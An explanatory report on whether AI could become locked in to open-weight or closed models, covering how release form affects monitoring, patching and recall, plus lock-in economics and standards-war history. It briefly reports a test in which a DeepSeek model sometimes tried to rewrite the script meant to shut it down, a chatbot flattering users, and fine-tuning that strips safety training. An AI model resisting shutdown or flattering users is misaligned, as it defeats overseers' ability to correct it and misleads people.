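# Path dependence in open and closed AI ecosystems, and the long-run capacity to oversee dangerous models

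## What would it mean for AI to be locked in to open or closed models?

Developers release artificial intelligence (AI) models in two main forms. Open-weight models are published as files that anyone can download. Closed models stay on the developer's own computers, or those of a few chosen partners, and people use them over the internet. Each form has its own ecosystem of modified models, software tools, hosting companies, engineers with particular skills, and rules that presuppose that form. AI would be locked in to open or closed models if developers and users stayed with one form because switching alone would leave each of them worse off, even if most would choose differently if they were starting afresh. This matters for safety because the form of release affects who can see how a model is used, who can repair it and who can withdraw it.

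### What a person can do with downloaded weights

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers, known as weights or parameters. The largest models have trillions of them. Training uses a great deal of computing time to adjust the weights until the model predicts text well, and the trained weights store what it has learned. Anyone with the weights, software to run them and enough hardware can use the model.

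Users of a closed model have no access to its weights. They send requests to a host, which runs the model on its computers and returns the answers. The host can filter and log requests, limit how often an account can send them, or close the account. These service-level safeguards are part of the host's system, so they don't apply to a copy of the weights run elsewhere.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline, with no log that the developer could read. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), they can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples to change its behaviour), remove its safety training in the same way, compress it for cheaper machines, connect it to tools so that it acts on its own, and pass the result on. None of this requires the developer's consent or knowledge. The resulting models are called derivative models,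 and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), they include thousands of text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

One test suggests that a provider's guardrails can make a large difference, though it covered a single behaviour in a single model. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek sometimes tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The rate was 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download a model get it without those guardrails.

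Hardware limits this freedom. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the analyst firm RedMonk says it is very unlikely that people will run it on their own machines. Most users of a model that size have to rent it from a hosting company. That company can log and filter requests, but it sets its own policy, and the developer has no technical means of compelling it to do either.

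### Open-weight, open-source and the forms in between

Most downloadable models are not open source in the strict sense used for software, though press reports often call them that. Open-source software has public code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for nearly any purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many model releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Many licences also restrict use. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a list of forbidden uses, and a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate licence, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Untangling AI Openness*. Even a model whose developer has published everything would still differ from open-source software, because programmers can read source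 code and work out what it does, but nobody can yet read weights that way.

Between a hosted service and an unrestricted download lie several intermediate forms:

- **Restricted licences.** Anyone can download the weights but may not do everything with them. Alibaba put a small version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under an ordinary open-source licence and the much larger version under one that limits commercial use.
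- **Staged release.** The developer holds a model closely at first and widens access step by step.
- **Structured access.** Selected outsiders get more than ordinary customers do, for a stated purpose. OpenAI has let the British government's AI Security Institute test models before release.
- **Hosting by third parties.** A cloud company runs the model for its own customers, either under contract with the developer of a closed model or simply by downloading an open one.

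Restricted licences do less for oversight than their wording suggests. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Llama although Meta's terms forbade it, and RedMonk adds that the law has not settled whether copyright, the usual basis of such licences, covers weights. A holder's technical ability to use a model therefore matters more than its legal right to do so. The clearest distinction in this range is whether the public can download the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but nobody can reverse the release.

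### Monitoring, patching and recall

Oversight capacity is the ability of developers, governments and outsiders to monitor, patch and recall models.

Monitoring means observing how people use a model to detect misuse. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails, on an open model, GPT-J, whose developers could not see their requests. If they had used a hosted model, their requests would have passed through a company's servers, where staff or software might have noticed them.

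Patching means changing a released model, or the system around it, to remove a fault or danger. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI edited its chatbot Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places before each user's words. xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line, and because it ran the service, users did not have to install anything. With an open model, as Tse and colleagues observe, a fix works only where the people running copies choose to adopt it.

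Recall means ending the availability or use of a model that has already been released. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, and returned ChatGPT to the earlier version. The publisher of a downloadable model cannot withdraw the copies people already have. DeepSeek had a similar problem, on a smaller scale, with a policy document on when it would withhold weights. It posted the policy on 3 December 2026, and by the next day the document was gone from its website. Readers had saved copies, so the Chinese news outlet 观察者网 could still describe the policy at length in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

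### Does openness destroy oversight, or does closure concentrate it?

Critics of open release point out that a developer who hosts a model can investigate abuse, cut off accounts, improve filters or shut the model down, but loses these powers over any copy that is downloaded. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the question then becomes whether anyone can control what others make of the model, rather than whether it was safe on the day of release. The critics worry about accidents as well as malice. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, and that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to the many products built on it. The lack of a catastrophe so far does not reassure the critics much. Özcan and colleagues argue that, because there is so little tracking, people may learn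 that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release.

Defenders of openness reply that when the host oversees a model, a company is overseeing its own product. Nobel and colleagues write that firms keep weights closed partly to protect a competitive lead, and that this shuts out independent scrutiny. Outside researchers who have the weights can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour, and some research into the inner workings of models is impossible without them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that public repositories such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models, also help observers track who has altered which model, though they don't reveal work done privately.

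Concentration can also hinder defenders, because a few firms decide which requests are too dangerous to allow. RedMonk recounts that when Hugging Face was fighting off an attack on its own systems, it tried to get help from leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked the work. The company instead defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from China.

Critics of openness and critics of closure can both be right about the same model. Critics of openness are concerned with the developer's power to act after release, while critics of closure are concerned with everyone else's power to check the developer. Either power may also go unused. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a statement by people from AI companies, universities and civil society groups, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) warned that a closed model without adequate monitoring loses the safety advantage of being closed, and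 that nobody could say how often hosts achieved that advantage in practice.

Tse and colleagues write that open release moves the capacity for oversight from the developer to the downstream ecosystem. This is a fair description of inspection, which outsiders gain the ability to do. It fits patching less well, because anyone can write a repair but nobody can make every user install it. It seems wrong for recall, because no one downstream can call in every copy.

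### Release practice from 2019 to 2026

Early models circulated freely, and OpenAI released GPT-1 with its weights in 2018. But in February 2019 the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, citing fears of spam and offensive output. It released larger versions in stages and published the complete weights nine months later. When it introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private.

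Meta tried a middle course between open and closed release in February 2023 by giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied. Within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta openly released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, that July.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, under a licence that allowed commercial use and modification. That month the chipmaker Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. In August OpenAI returned to releasing open-weight models with gpt-oss.

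By the autumn of 2026, 51% of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking were open in some way. The strongest American models were closed and, with rare exceptions, the strongest open models were Chinese. Meta had also launched a closed model, Muse Spark. In July, the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement in October. In December, a short-lived DeepSeek policy reaffirmed the company's commitment to open weights but set conditions on releasing them. *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the company would test models without service-level safeguards before making them available for download, and would withhold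 the most capable ones unless it could document a sufficient margin of safety.

### From early choices to later oversight

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. Open models could still lead in 2035 because they were cheaper and better, so a lasting lead would not by itself show path dependence. The lead would be path dependent only if a different start, such as DeepSeek keeping R1 closed, could have led to a different and equally stable result.

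Lock-in is one way such a result can hold. AI hardware is already an example. In practice, developers who want to use Nvidia's chips have to work with its proprietary programming interface, CUDA, and Nobel and colleagues note that developers find it hard to switch once they have built their systems around it. Each firm stays because leaving would be expensive, regardless of what the industry as a whole might prefer.

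Lock-in is different from the irreversibility of a single release. R1 will remain available whatever DeepSeek does next, because copies exist outside its control, but DeepSeek could still keep its next model closed. One permanent release therefore does not show that an ecosystem is locked in. An ecosystem could also be locked in to closed models even though their developers could publish the weights tomorrow.

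The argument that early release decisions shape the long-run oversight of dangerous models needs three things to be true:

1. Early choices persist. The tools, skills, business models and laws that form around an early favourite keep later developers and users with it.
2. The form of release fixes which oversight tools exist. Hosting makes central monitoring, patching and recall possible; downloadable weights rule them out, or at least weaken them badly, while opening the model to inspection.
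3. The loss or gain of those tools outlasts the models concerned. Derivative models, habits and institutions carry the effect forward after the original models are obsolete.

Any of these could fail on its own. The record since 2019 counts against the simplest version of persistence, in which individual developers can't change course. OpenAI went from open to closed and back, and Meta moved from open towards closed. Their customers, hosts and regulators may not be able to change as easily. The claim that the form of release determines which oversight tools are available would be weaker if hosts of closed models seldom monitored them, or if nearly everyone reached open models through a few hosts willing to monitor them. The effect might also fade if old open models became harmless as defences improved and newer systems overtook them.

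Today's release decisions are a turning point for oversight only if early choices persist and the form of release greatly affects oversight. If early choices persist but the form of release makes little difference to oversight, lock-in is mainly a problem of competition. If the form of release matters a great deal but early choices do not persist, governments and developers can decide again with each generation of models, and a mistaken release does lasting harm only through the copies already in circulation.

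## When does economic theory say an early lead will last?

An early lead can last, even if the leader is no better than its rival, when each new user makes a product more attractive to the next. A small lead then draws in more users, who enlarge it. The best-known formal account, economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), showed that chance events can commit an economy to one technology, which need not be the better one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may then fail to dislodge it.

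### Arthur's model

Two technologies compete to replace an outdated one, and the contest runs as follows:

1. People keep their old equipment until it wears out. Each then has to choose one of the new technologies, and keeps it for good.
2. Half of them have a natural preference for the first technology and half for the second.
3. The value of a technology to a new adopter also depends on how many people have already chosen it.
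4. Each adopter picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, without considering what later adopters will do.
5. The old equipment wears out in an unpredictable order.

An outside observer knows everything except that order. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the paper, Arthur defined "small events" as events outside the observer's knowledge. They need not be trivial or involve anyone acting irrationally.

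When two technologies compete, whether an early lead lasts depends on how popularity affects their value. Hydroelectric power becomes less attractive as it spreads, because builders use up the best dam sites. When technologies behave this way, a lead corrects itself and the two end up sharing the market. They also end up with equal shares if popularity makes no difference to their value, because accidents of timing average out. But if popularity keeps making a technology more valuable, one of the two eventually wins every new adopter. An observer can predict that this will happen but not which technology will win.

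### A worked example: hosted against open models

Suppose that half of adopters prefer hosted AI models, which are worth 10 to them against 6 for open ones, and that the other half have the opposite tastes. Each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value. The numbers are purely illustrative. If H people have already chosen hosted models and O people have chosen open ones, a new adopter faces these values:

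| | Hosted model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers hosted | 10 + 0.1H | 6 + 0.1O |
| Adopter who prefers open | 6 + 0.1H | 10 + 0.1O |

At first everyone follows their own taste, because the lead is too small for a benefit of 0.1 per person to outweigh a difference in taste of 4. At a lead of 40 the two are equal, and the example assumes that people still follow their taste. Once hosted models are 41 ahead, even people who prefer open models do better by choosing hosted ones, so everyone chooses hosted models and the lead grows with each new adopter. The same happens in reverse if open models get 41 ahead.

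Until then, the lead follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability at each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. The average time to lock-in follows from the square of the lead. If the lead is L, the next adopter changes its square to either (L + 1)² or (L − 1)², which average L² + 1, so the squared lead grows by one per adopter on average. The walk stops when the square reaches 41², so lock-in takes an average of 1,681 adopters.

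Halving the network effect, to 0.05 per adopter, doubles the lead needed to outweigh taste. Lock-in then happens at a lead of 81, after an average of 6,561 adopters, almost four times as many as before. These figures don't convert into years, because an adopter might be one programmer or a whole government department.

The even split in tastes matters. If 55% of adopters preferred hosted models, the random walk would drift in favour of those models, and the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives open models about one chance in 3,700 of winning. With a network effect ten times as strong, lock-in happens at a lead of 5, and open models' chance rises to 27%. The less popular option can therefore win through early accidents when network effects are strong, but when they are weak the more popular option nearly always wins. In that case its lasting lead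 is little evidence of path dependence.

Lock-in also requires the network effect to keep growing. If only the first 30 adopters of each option added to its value, a larger following could never be worth more than 3, which is less than the difference in taste. Both options would then keep their natural supporters indefinitely. Arthur accepted that technologies can share a market when the gains from adoption level off.

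### How much better must a challenger be?

Suppose hosted models are 100 adopters ahead, and this lead makes them worth an extra 10 to every new adopter. Someone who prefers open models then values hosted models at 16 and open models at 10, so open models have to improve by more than 6 to win that person over. Someone who prefers hosted models values them at 20 and open models at 6, so open models have to improve by more than 14.

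An improvement of 7 would win back half of new adopters for open models, but they would probably still not take over. The lead would move at random again until it reached a new lock-in point, at 111 for hosted models or 29 for open models. It would start at 100, which is 11 steps from the first and 71 from the second, so open models would have about a 13% chance of taking over.

Delay makes the task harder because each new adopter of the leading option adds 0.1 to the improvement required. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this literature, cites a rule of thumb from Intel's Andy Grove that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better". Arthur warned that small subsidies will not revive the excluded technology, while large ones will swing the whole market and drive out the leader. A government that wanted both technologies to survive would find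 it hard to set the right amount.

### What ties users to the leader

The 0.1 in the example could stand for several things. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) distinguishes direct network effects, where users benefit from each other's presence, as on a telephone network, from indirect ones, which work through a related market. For example, a type of computer with more owners attracts more software. Direct effects are probably weak for AI models, because a chatbot's answers don't improve when a neighbour starts using it. Indirect effects are more plausible, since a widely used model gives toolmakers, hosting companies and engineers a reason to specialise in it.

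Switching costs tie users to their own past choices rather than to other people's. They arise when a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it to switch to another. A company that has built and tested its software around one model would have to redo some of that work to change models, even if it were the only customer. New customers have made no such investment. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs obstruct a rival that needs to take existing customers but can help a small one that seeks only new customers, because the established firm may keep its price high to profit from the customers it already has.

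Expectations can tip a market before anyone has a lead. Suppose an adopter prefers open models by 4 units of benefit, but gains 0.1 from each later adopter who makes the same choice. If the adopter expects the next 100 people to choose hosted models, the expected gain of 10 outweighs the preference. The adopter then chooses a hosted model too, which helps make the expectation come true. This can't happen in Arthur's model, where adopters ignore the future. Farrell and Klemperer note that an early lead may be even more powerful than in his model if people treat it as a sign of who will win. But if everyone expects a newcomer to take over, it often will, even if it is worse.

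Arthur also assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology, but the owner of a closed model can buy a lead. In the worked example, a company could start by offering hosted models at a discount of just over 4, which would attract everyone, and reduce the discount as its following grew. By the time it was 41 ahead, it would have given away little more than 82 in total and would no longer need a discount. Klemperer argues that this biases markets towards proprietary technologies, because the seller of an open one cannot recover its early losses by charging more later. The publisher of an open-weight model has much the same problem if other companies can host the weights and undercut it. Openness can still attract early users, however, because they can expect competition to keep later prices down.

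Farrell and Klemperer call the result "excess early power", meaning that early adopters' preferences count for too much in the final outcome. Suppose the first 41 adopters prefer hosted models and the next 1,000 prefer open ones. All 1,041 choose hosted models. If the first 41 had chosen open models instead, they would have lost 4 each, or 164, and the later adopters would have gained 4,000. Yet no later adopter is making a mistake, since even the first of them gets 10.1 from a hosted model and would get only 10 from an open one. The loss comes from the order in which people arrived, so persuading the later adopters to be braver would not recover it.

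### What weakens an early lead

A company can multi-home, or use both options at once, by running a hosted model for some tasks and an open one for others. It then benefits from both models' followings and doesn't have to guess which will win. It has already learned to use both, so it can move work between them at little extra expense. Suppliers can multi-home too, and a toolmaker that supports both kinds of model removes part of the indirect network effect for everyone. However, maintaining two systems costs money, and a leading firm can use exclusive contracts to stop its customers or suppliers from multi-homing.

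Converters let users of one product draw on what people have built for its rival. A common format for requests would do some of this for AI models, because a program written for one could then call another. If a converter gave users of each option half the benefit of the other's user base, it would halve the advantage of being ahead, and lock-in in the worked example would require a lead of 81 instead of 41. A perfect converter would prevent lock-in. Converters also lower switching costs and make it less important to predict the winner.

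New product generations let people choose again, which Arthur's adopters never get to do. How much this weakens a lead depends on how much of the lead carries over. If a new generation made half of a 100-adopter lead irrelevant, the remaining 50 would still be enough for lock-in. If it wiped out 70, people would go back to following their own tastes, although the leader would still have an 87% chance of winning from its remaining lead of 30. A new generation also reduces switching costs if customers have to rebuild their systems anyway, and it can make people less sure who will win. Rapid market growth also helps challengers, because someone who leaves the leader doesn't have to wait long for others to join them.

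All of these reduce the power of early adopters, since later ones lose less by choosing differently. Spulber's *Unlocking Technology* (2008) goes further and argues that lock-in is rare. In his view, network effects matter mainly in computing, communications and some electronics, where firms already have good reasons to make their products work together and to help customers coordinate. AI belongs to those industries, so whether his argument applies to it depends on whether AI firms will do these things. Farrell and Klemperer are less confident that they will. A dominant firm often earns more when its products are incompatible with its rivals', because compatibility removes the advantage of having more users.

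### When is a lasting lead a mistake?

A choice can persist without doing any harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three degrees of path dependence:

1. **First degree.** An early choice persists, but the result is as good as any alternative. Driving on the left rather than the right is an example.
2. **Second degree.** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when it mattered.
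3. **Third degree.** The choice is worse, and there is or was a feasible way to recognise and reach something better, yet people do not take it. This is a remediable error.

Policy could have done better only if the error was remediable. If the outcome is as good as any other, there is nothing to correct. If the mistake was unforeseeable, a government at the time would have had no better information than anyone else. And if organising a switch would cost more than people would gain from it, staying put is not a remediable error. On this view, showing that an early choice has persisted is not enough to justify intervention.

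Liebowitz and Margolis were replying partly to the economic historian Paul David, whose *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) argued that competition led typewriter makers to standardise too early on the wrong keyboard, and that uncoordinated decisions kept it in place. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that David is claiming an error that could have been remedied, and that the keyboard's persistence alone cannot support this claim. They argue that if a better path exists and people know about it, those who stand to gain will pay to bring it about. The owner of a better technology, for instance, can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. They also find Arthur's set-up odd, because if a technology's value rises with the number of earlier adopters, anyone who understood this would wait for others to go first.

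David (2000) objected in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that this definition makes lock-in almost impossible. If everyone knew they would gain from a change after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have made it. He used "lock-in" for any stable state, good or bad, that a system leaves only after an outside shock. He added that high costs of escape may be the avoidable result of an early choice, and that a government may be able to fix what private bargaining cannot.

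Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger argument about the burden of proof, and David himself said that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. But David's distinction between private and public remedies matters a lot for dangerous AI models, because private remedies depend on whether the people who would benefit can pay for them.

### Harm to people outside the market

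Adopters in these economic models consider only what a technology is worth to themselves. Overseeing dangerous AI models is largely about harm to other people, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the help of AI. Those patients may never have used the AI model, and they have no practical way to pay its users to choose another.

Suppose that one option in the worked example, either the hosted or the open one, causes an expected harm of 5 to outsiders each time someone adopts it. (In reality, a few malicious users would probably cause most of the harm.) Adopters ignore this harm, so the harmful option still wins half the time. If 1,000 people end up with it, outsiders are 5,000 worse off than if everyone had chosen the other option, and because tastes are evenly split, the adopters as a group are no better off. No company can profit by correcting this, because the people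 who would gain are not its customers.

This undermines Liebowitz and Margolis's reason for thinking that remediable errors are rare, but not their definition of such errors, which depends on the total benefit to society.

Harm to outsiders would justify intervention even without network effects, but network effects make the timing important. If a government charged adopters of the harmful option 5 each from the start, everyone would choose the safer one, because the charge exceeds the difference in taste. Once the harmful option was 100 adopters ahead, the same charge would change nobody's decision, because even people who preferred the safer option would get 11 from the harmful one after paying, compared with 10 from the safer one.

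Early intervention is cheap only if the government knows which option is more dangerous. If it misjudges this, a charge of 5 will lock in the more dangerous one just as easily. David advised governments to improve the information behind such choices and to delay commitment where they can, rather than pick winners.

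## How often have standards wars ended in lasting lock-in?

There is no reliable rate of lasting lock-in, because nobody has a full count of standards wars and economists tend to study the famous ones, which may not be typical. The evidence suggests that a leading brand rarely holds off a clearly better rival for more than a few years. In the largest body of market data, which covers 19 kinds of computer product, the lead changed hands in 17 of them, over an average of about nine years. However, a few shared standards have lasted for generations, including the QWERTY keyboard, which is still in use even though computers have replaced typewriters.

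### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. The metal arms that carried its letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and rearranging the keys reduced the problem. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the QWERTY layout. QWERTY's early lead was tiny, as David puts the number of QWERTY machines in the United States at not much above 5,000 at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon sold typewriters without arms that could jam. Some used the Ideal layout, in which one row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

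David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which emerged in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Rearranging a machine's keys was cheap but retraining a typist was hard, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. By the 1980s the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard to a rival layout, Dvorak, so converting the hardware cost nothing. QWERTY remained dominant because typists would still have had to retrain.

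QWERTY has clearly survived, but researchers dispute whether it is inferior to Dvorak. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly showed that retraining typists on Dvorak would repay its cost within ten days of their returning to full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy's report at an organisation that promoted Dvorak, and they describe the report's flaws in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Fourteen typists spent 83 hours on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%.

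However, the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the early and late progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Correcting for this would raise the gain to roughly 50%, still below the Dvorak group's 75%. The Navy's report also doesn't explain how either group was chosen. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the Dvorak layout, was the Navy's leading expert on studies of this kind, and according to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, he ran the experiment himself.

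Strong ran his own test for the US government, published by the General Services Administration as *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956). He compared ten typists who switched to Dvorak with ten who received the same instruction on QWERTY, and advised against converting. Strong also made the charge against Dvorak, so neither side's main study comes from a neutral party. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) goes further than Liebowitz and Margolis and argues that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient adaptations to local needs.

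The QWERTY keyboard is good evidence that a standard can outlast its original purpose, but it does little to show that such persistence is very harmful. If the Dvorak layout is only slightly faster, most typists are right not to retrain.

### Railway gauges in North America

The drawback of incompatible railways is easier to see, because a train can't run onto track of a different gauge (the distance between the rails). *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that new railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. Once a line was built, its owners were reluctant to convert it unless their neighbours converted too.

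Early railways in the American South used a gauge of five feet, while the most common gauge in the North was 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two met, workers had to move freight from one train to another or change the wheels under the cars. These workarounds helped the two gauges persist by making the difference tolerable.

The southern companies ended the split by acting together. Their representatives met early in 1886 and set a date, and crews drove in spikes in advance where the rail would go. Over two days, 31 May and 1 June, they moved one rail three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of line. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the northern one for trains to run on both.

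The southern gauge had lasted about half a century. The economic historian Douglas Puffert attributes the convergence to growing long-distance traffic and cooperation between companies. Growing traffic made it more expensive to keep a separate gauge, and the companies that paid for the conversion could expect to recover some of the cost from through trains. There were also few enough companies to agree on a date, whereas there were too many typists to coordinate a switch. But growing trade doesn't always bring conversion. Most of Spain's conventional network still has a wider gauge than France's because of decisions made in the 1840s.

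### VHS, Betamax and DIVX

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, a year before its rival JVC introduced VHS, which used incompatible cassettes. Betamax's early lead was not enough to win the market. In *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (1992), Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom found that the format accounted for most production until 1977, fell behind in 1978 and never regained the lead, although its own sales kept growing until the mid-1980s. By 1988 Sony was selling VHS machines itself.

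VHS had a real advantage over Betamax, although it is often cited as an inferior product that won. Its first cassettes could record for two hours, long enough for most films, while the first Betamax cassettes lasted one. JVC also persuaded more manufacturers to adopt its format. Network effects then enlarged the lead, because more VHS owners meant more films to rent on VHS. Statistical studies of American sales by Hiroshi Ohashi and Sangin Park both found such effects, and Park attributed most of VHS's sales advantage in the 1980s to them. VHS overcame Betamax's head start of a year or two and then kept its own lead for about two decades, until a new generation of technology, the DVD, displaced it.

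DVDs also faced a challenger called DIVX, a variant that the retailer Circuit City announced in September 1997, a few months after DVDs reached American shops. A customer bought a DIVX disc for about the price of a rental and could watch it for 48 hours after first playing it. After that, the player charged for further viewings by contacting a central computer over the telephone line. DIVX players could also play ordinary DVDs, but DIVX discs did not work in DVD players. David Dranove and Neil Gandal found that the announcement alone temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD, which suggests that some buyers waited to see which format would win. Circuit City abandoned DIVX in June 1999.

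Like the operator of a hosted AI model, DIVX's operator kept control over what customers could do after they had bought the product. When the central system closed in 2001, customers could no longer play the discs that depended on it. Some early DVD enthusiasts campaigned against DIVX partly because the player reported back to the company. Others objected to the price of the players or the limited choice of films, so its failure does not show that buyers will always reject such control.

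### Nineteen markets for computer products

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) studied how often a better product wins, which case histories can't show. They followed 19 markets for personal computer products and services in the 1980s and 1990s, including word processors, web browsers and microprocessors. They chose this industry because economists expected network effects to be strong there.

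The researchers measured quality from magazine reviews. Two trained raters read the reviews of each product for each year and scored the wording from 2 to 10. The researchers measured the size of a product's network by its market share over the previous three years, because they estimated that buyers replaced or upgraded software about every three years, and copies no longer in use would not attract new buyers.

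The average leader lasted 3.8 years. Across all the markets, one product overtook another in market share 34 times. In 30 of these cases, the product that moved ahead already had better reviews, or had overtaken its rival in quality that year or a few years before. It took an average of 2.2 years for a product to gain the lead in sales after gaining it in quality. Some of the best-known contests went as follows:

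| Challenger and leader | Challenger rated better | Challenger led in sales |
|---|---|---|
| WordPerfect against WordStar | 1985 | 1989 |
| Quicken against Managing Your Money | 1988 | 1990 |
| Excel against Lotus | 1989 | 1993 |
| Word against WordPerfect | 1991 | 1993 |

Personal finance programs such as Quicken have weak network effects, because people rarely share their household accounts. Spreadsheets and word processors have stronger ones, and better products generally took longer to win in those markets. In a later summary of the same research, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) wrote that a better product took three to five years to become dominant after entering the market.

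A separate analysis estimated the chance that a smaller product would take the lead once it was better than its rival. Each extra point of quality raised the odds by about 37%, while the relative size of the two networks had no statistically clear effect. In 18 other cases, one product overtook another in quality without any change in market position. In eight of these, the better product was already the larger one. In six, it was a small brand or its advantage was brief. The remaining four may reflect gaps in the data. The six are the most likely to include good products that a leader's network kept out, though some probably just failed to stay ahead in quality.

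The *Journal of Marketing Research* printed several commentaries alongside the study. Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, objected that the data include only products that companies actually launched, so they omit any firm that decided a leader's network was unbeatable and never entered. Steven Shugan made a related point about companies that try and fail to catch up, such as 3dfx, once the leading maker of video cards, which went bankrupt after releasing its new generation several months late. Tellis and colleagues replied that some brands had entered with lower quality than their rivals and improved later. This shows that some firms entered before they had a superior product, but not how many firms never entered.

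Ratchford also pointed to Microsoft's operating systems, DOS and then Windows, which had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than Apple's Macintosh or the open-source system Linux. He would expect network effects to be strongest in operating systems, since people choose them partly for the programs that run on them. The study could hardly have detected this kind of lock-in, because it treated PC and Macintosh products as separate markets. It also counted the move from DOS to Windows as a better product overtaking the leader. But Microsoft owned both, and Windows could run DOS programs, so customers could switch without giving up the programs they already had.

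Excel replaced Lotus on the same kind of computer, and both were proprietary. The equivalent in AI would be one hosted model replacing another. Users could make that kind of switch often and still be locked in to hosted models, so it would be weak evidence that they could move to open ones.

Another dispute was over whether quality or network size had the stronger effect. Peter Rossi noted that in the most reliable statistical model, the coefficient for network size was almost twice the one for quality. That comparison means little on its own, because the study measured the two on different scales. Tellis and colleagues recalculated the figures on a common scale and got 0.345 for quality and 0.197 for network size, which suggests that quality mattered more but network size still mattered a good deal. David Reibstein warned that both estimates could be wrong because the study left out advertising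 and distribution. The researchers accepted this, but argued that the omissions inflated both effects and so did not undermine the comparison.

The quality scores may also partly reflect the popularity they were supposed to predict. Tellis and colleagues gave their raters a scale on which the description of the top score begins with "A market leader". One of the phrases that earned this score was that a product had a very good chance of establishing a new standard, and a reviewer who wrote that was partly forecasting sales. The researchers tested for this problem and found that earlier ratings predicted later market share, while earlier market share did not predict later ratings. Rossi answered that a weather forecast also comes before the weather without causing it. The data would look much the same if reviewers were just good at spotting winners.

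Finally, a successful company can use its profits to improve a poor product. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan observed that Microsoft did this, turning a poor first web browser into a good one. If a company wins its customers before it improves the product, a study that begins after the improvement will make it look as if the company won on quality. The researchers' test looked only at short-run effects, so it doesn't rule out this possibility.

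The study is still strong evidence that a large following does not protect a software brand indefinitely, but it is much weaker evidence about operating systems and about products that never reached the market.

### Experiments with competing platforms

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which option is better. Hossain and Morgan did this in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009) with 80 participants, who played in groups of four. Each contest lasted 15 rounds. In most contests, participants had only the worse of two trading platforms for the first five rounds, then could choose between the two.

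Hossain and Morgan ran 60 contests between platforms. HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reports that every group settled on one platform, and never the worse one. When the better platform also charged a higher entry fee, people moved to it more slowly, but it had 90% of the market after four rounds. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) took the results as a reason to abandon the theory of lock-in, except perhaps for cases such as languages, where switching is truly difficult.

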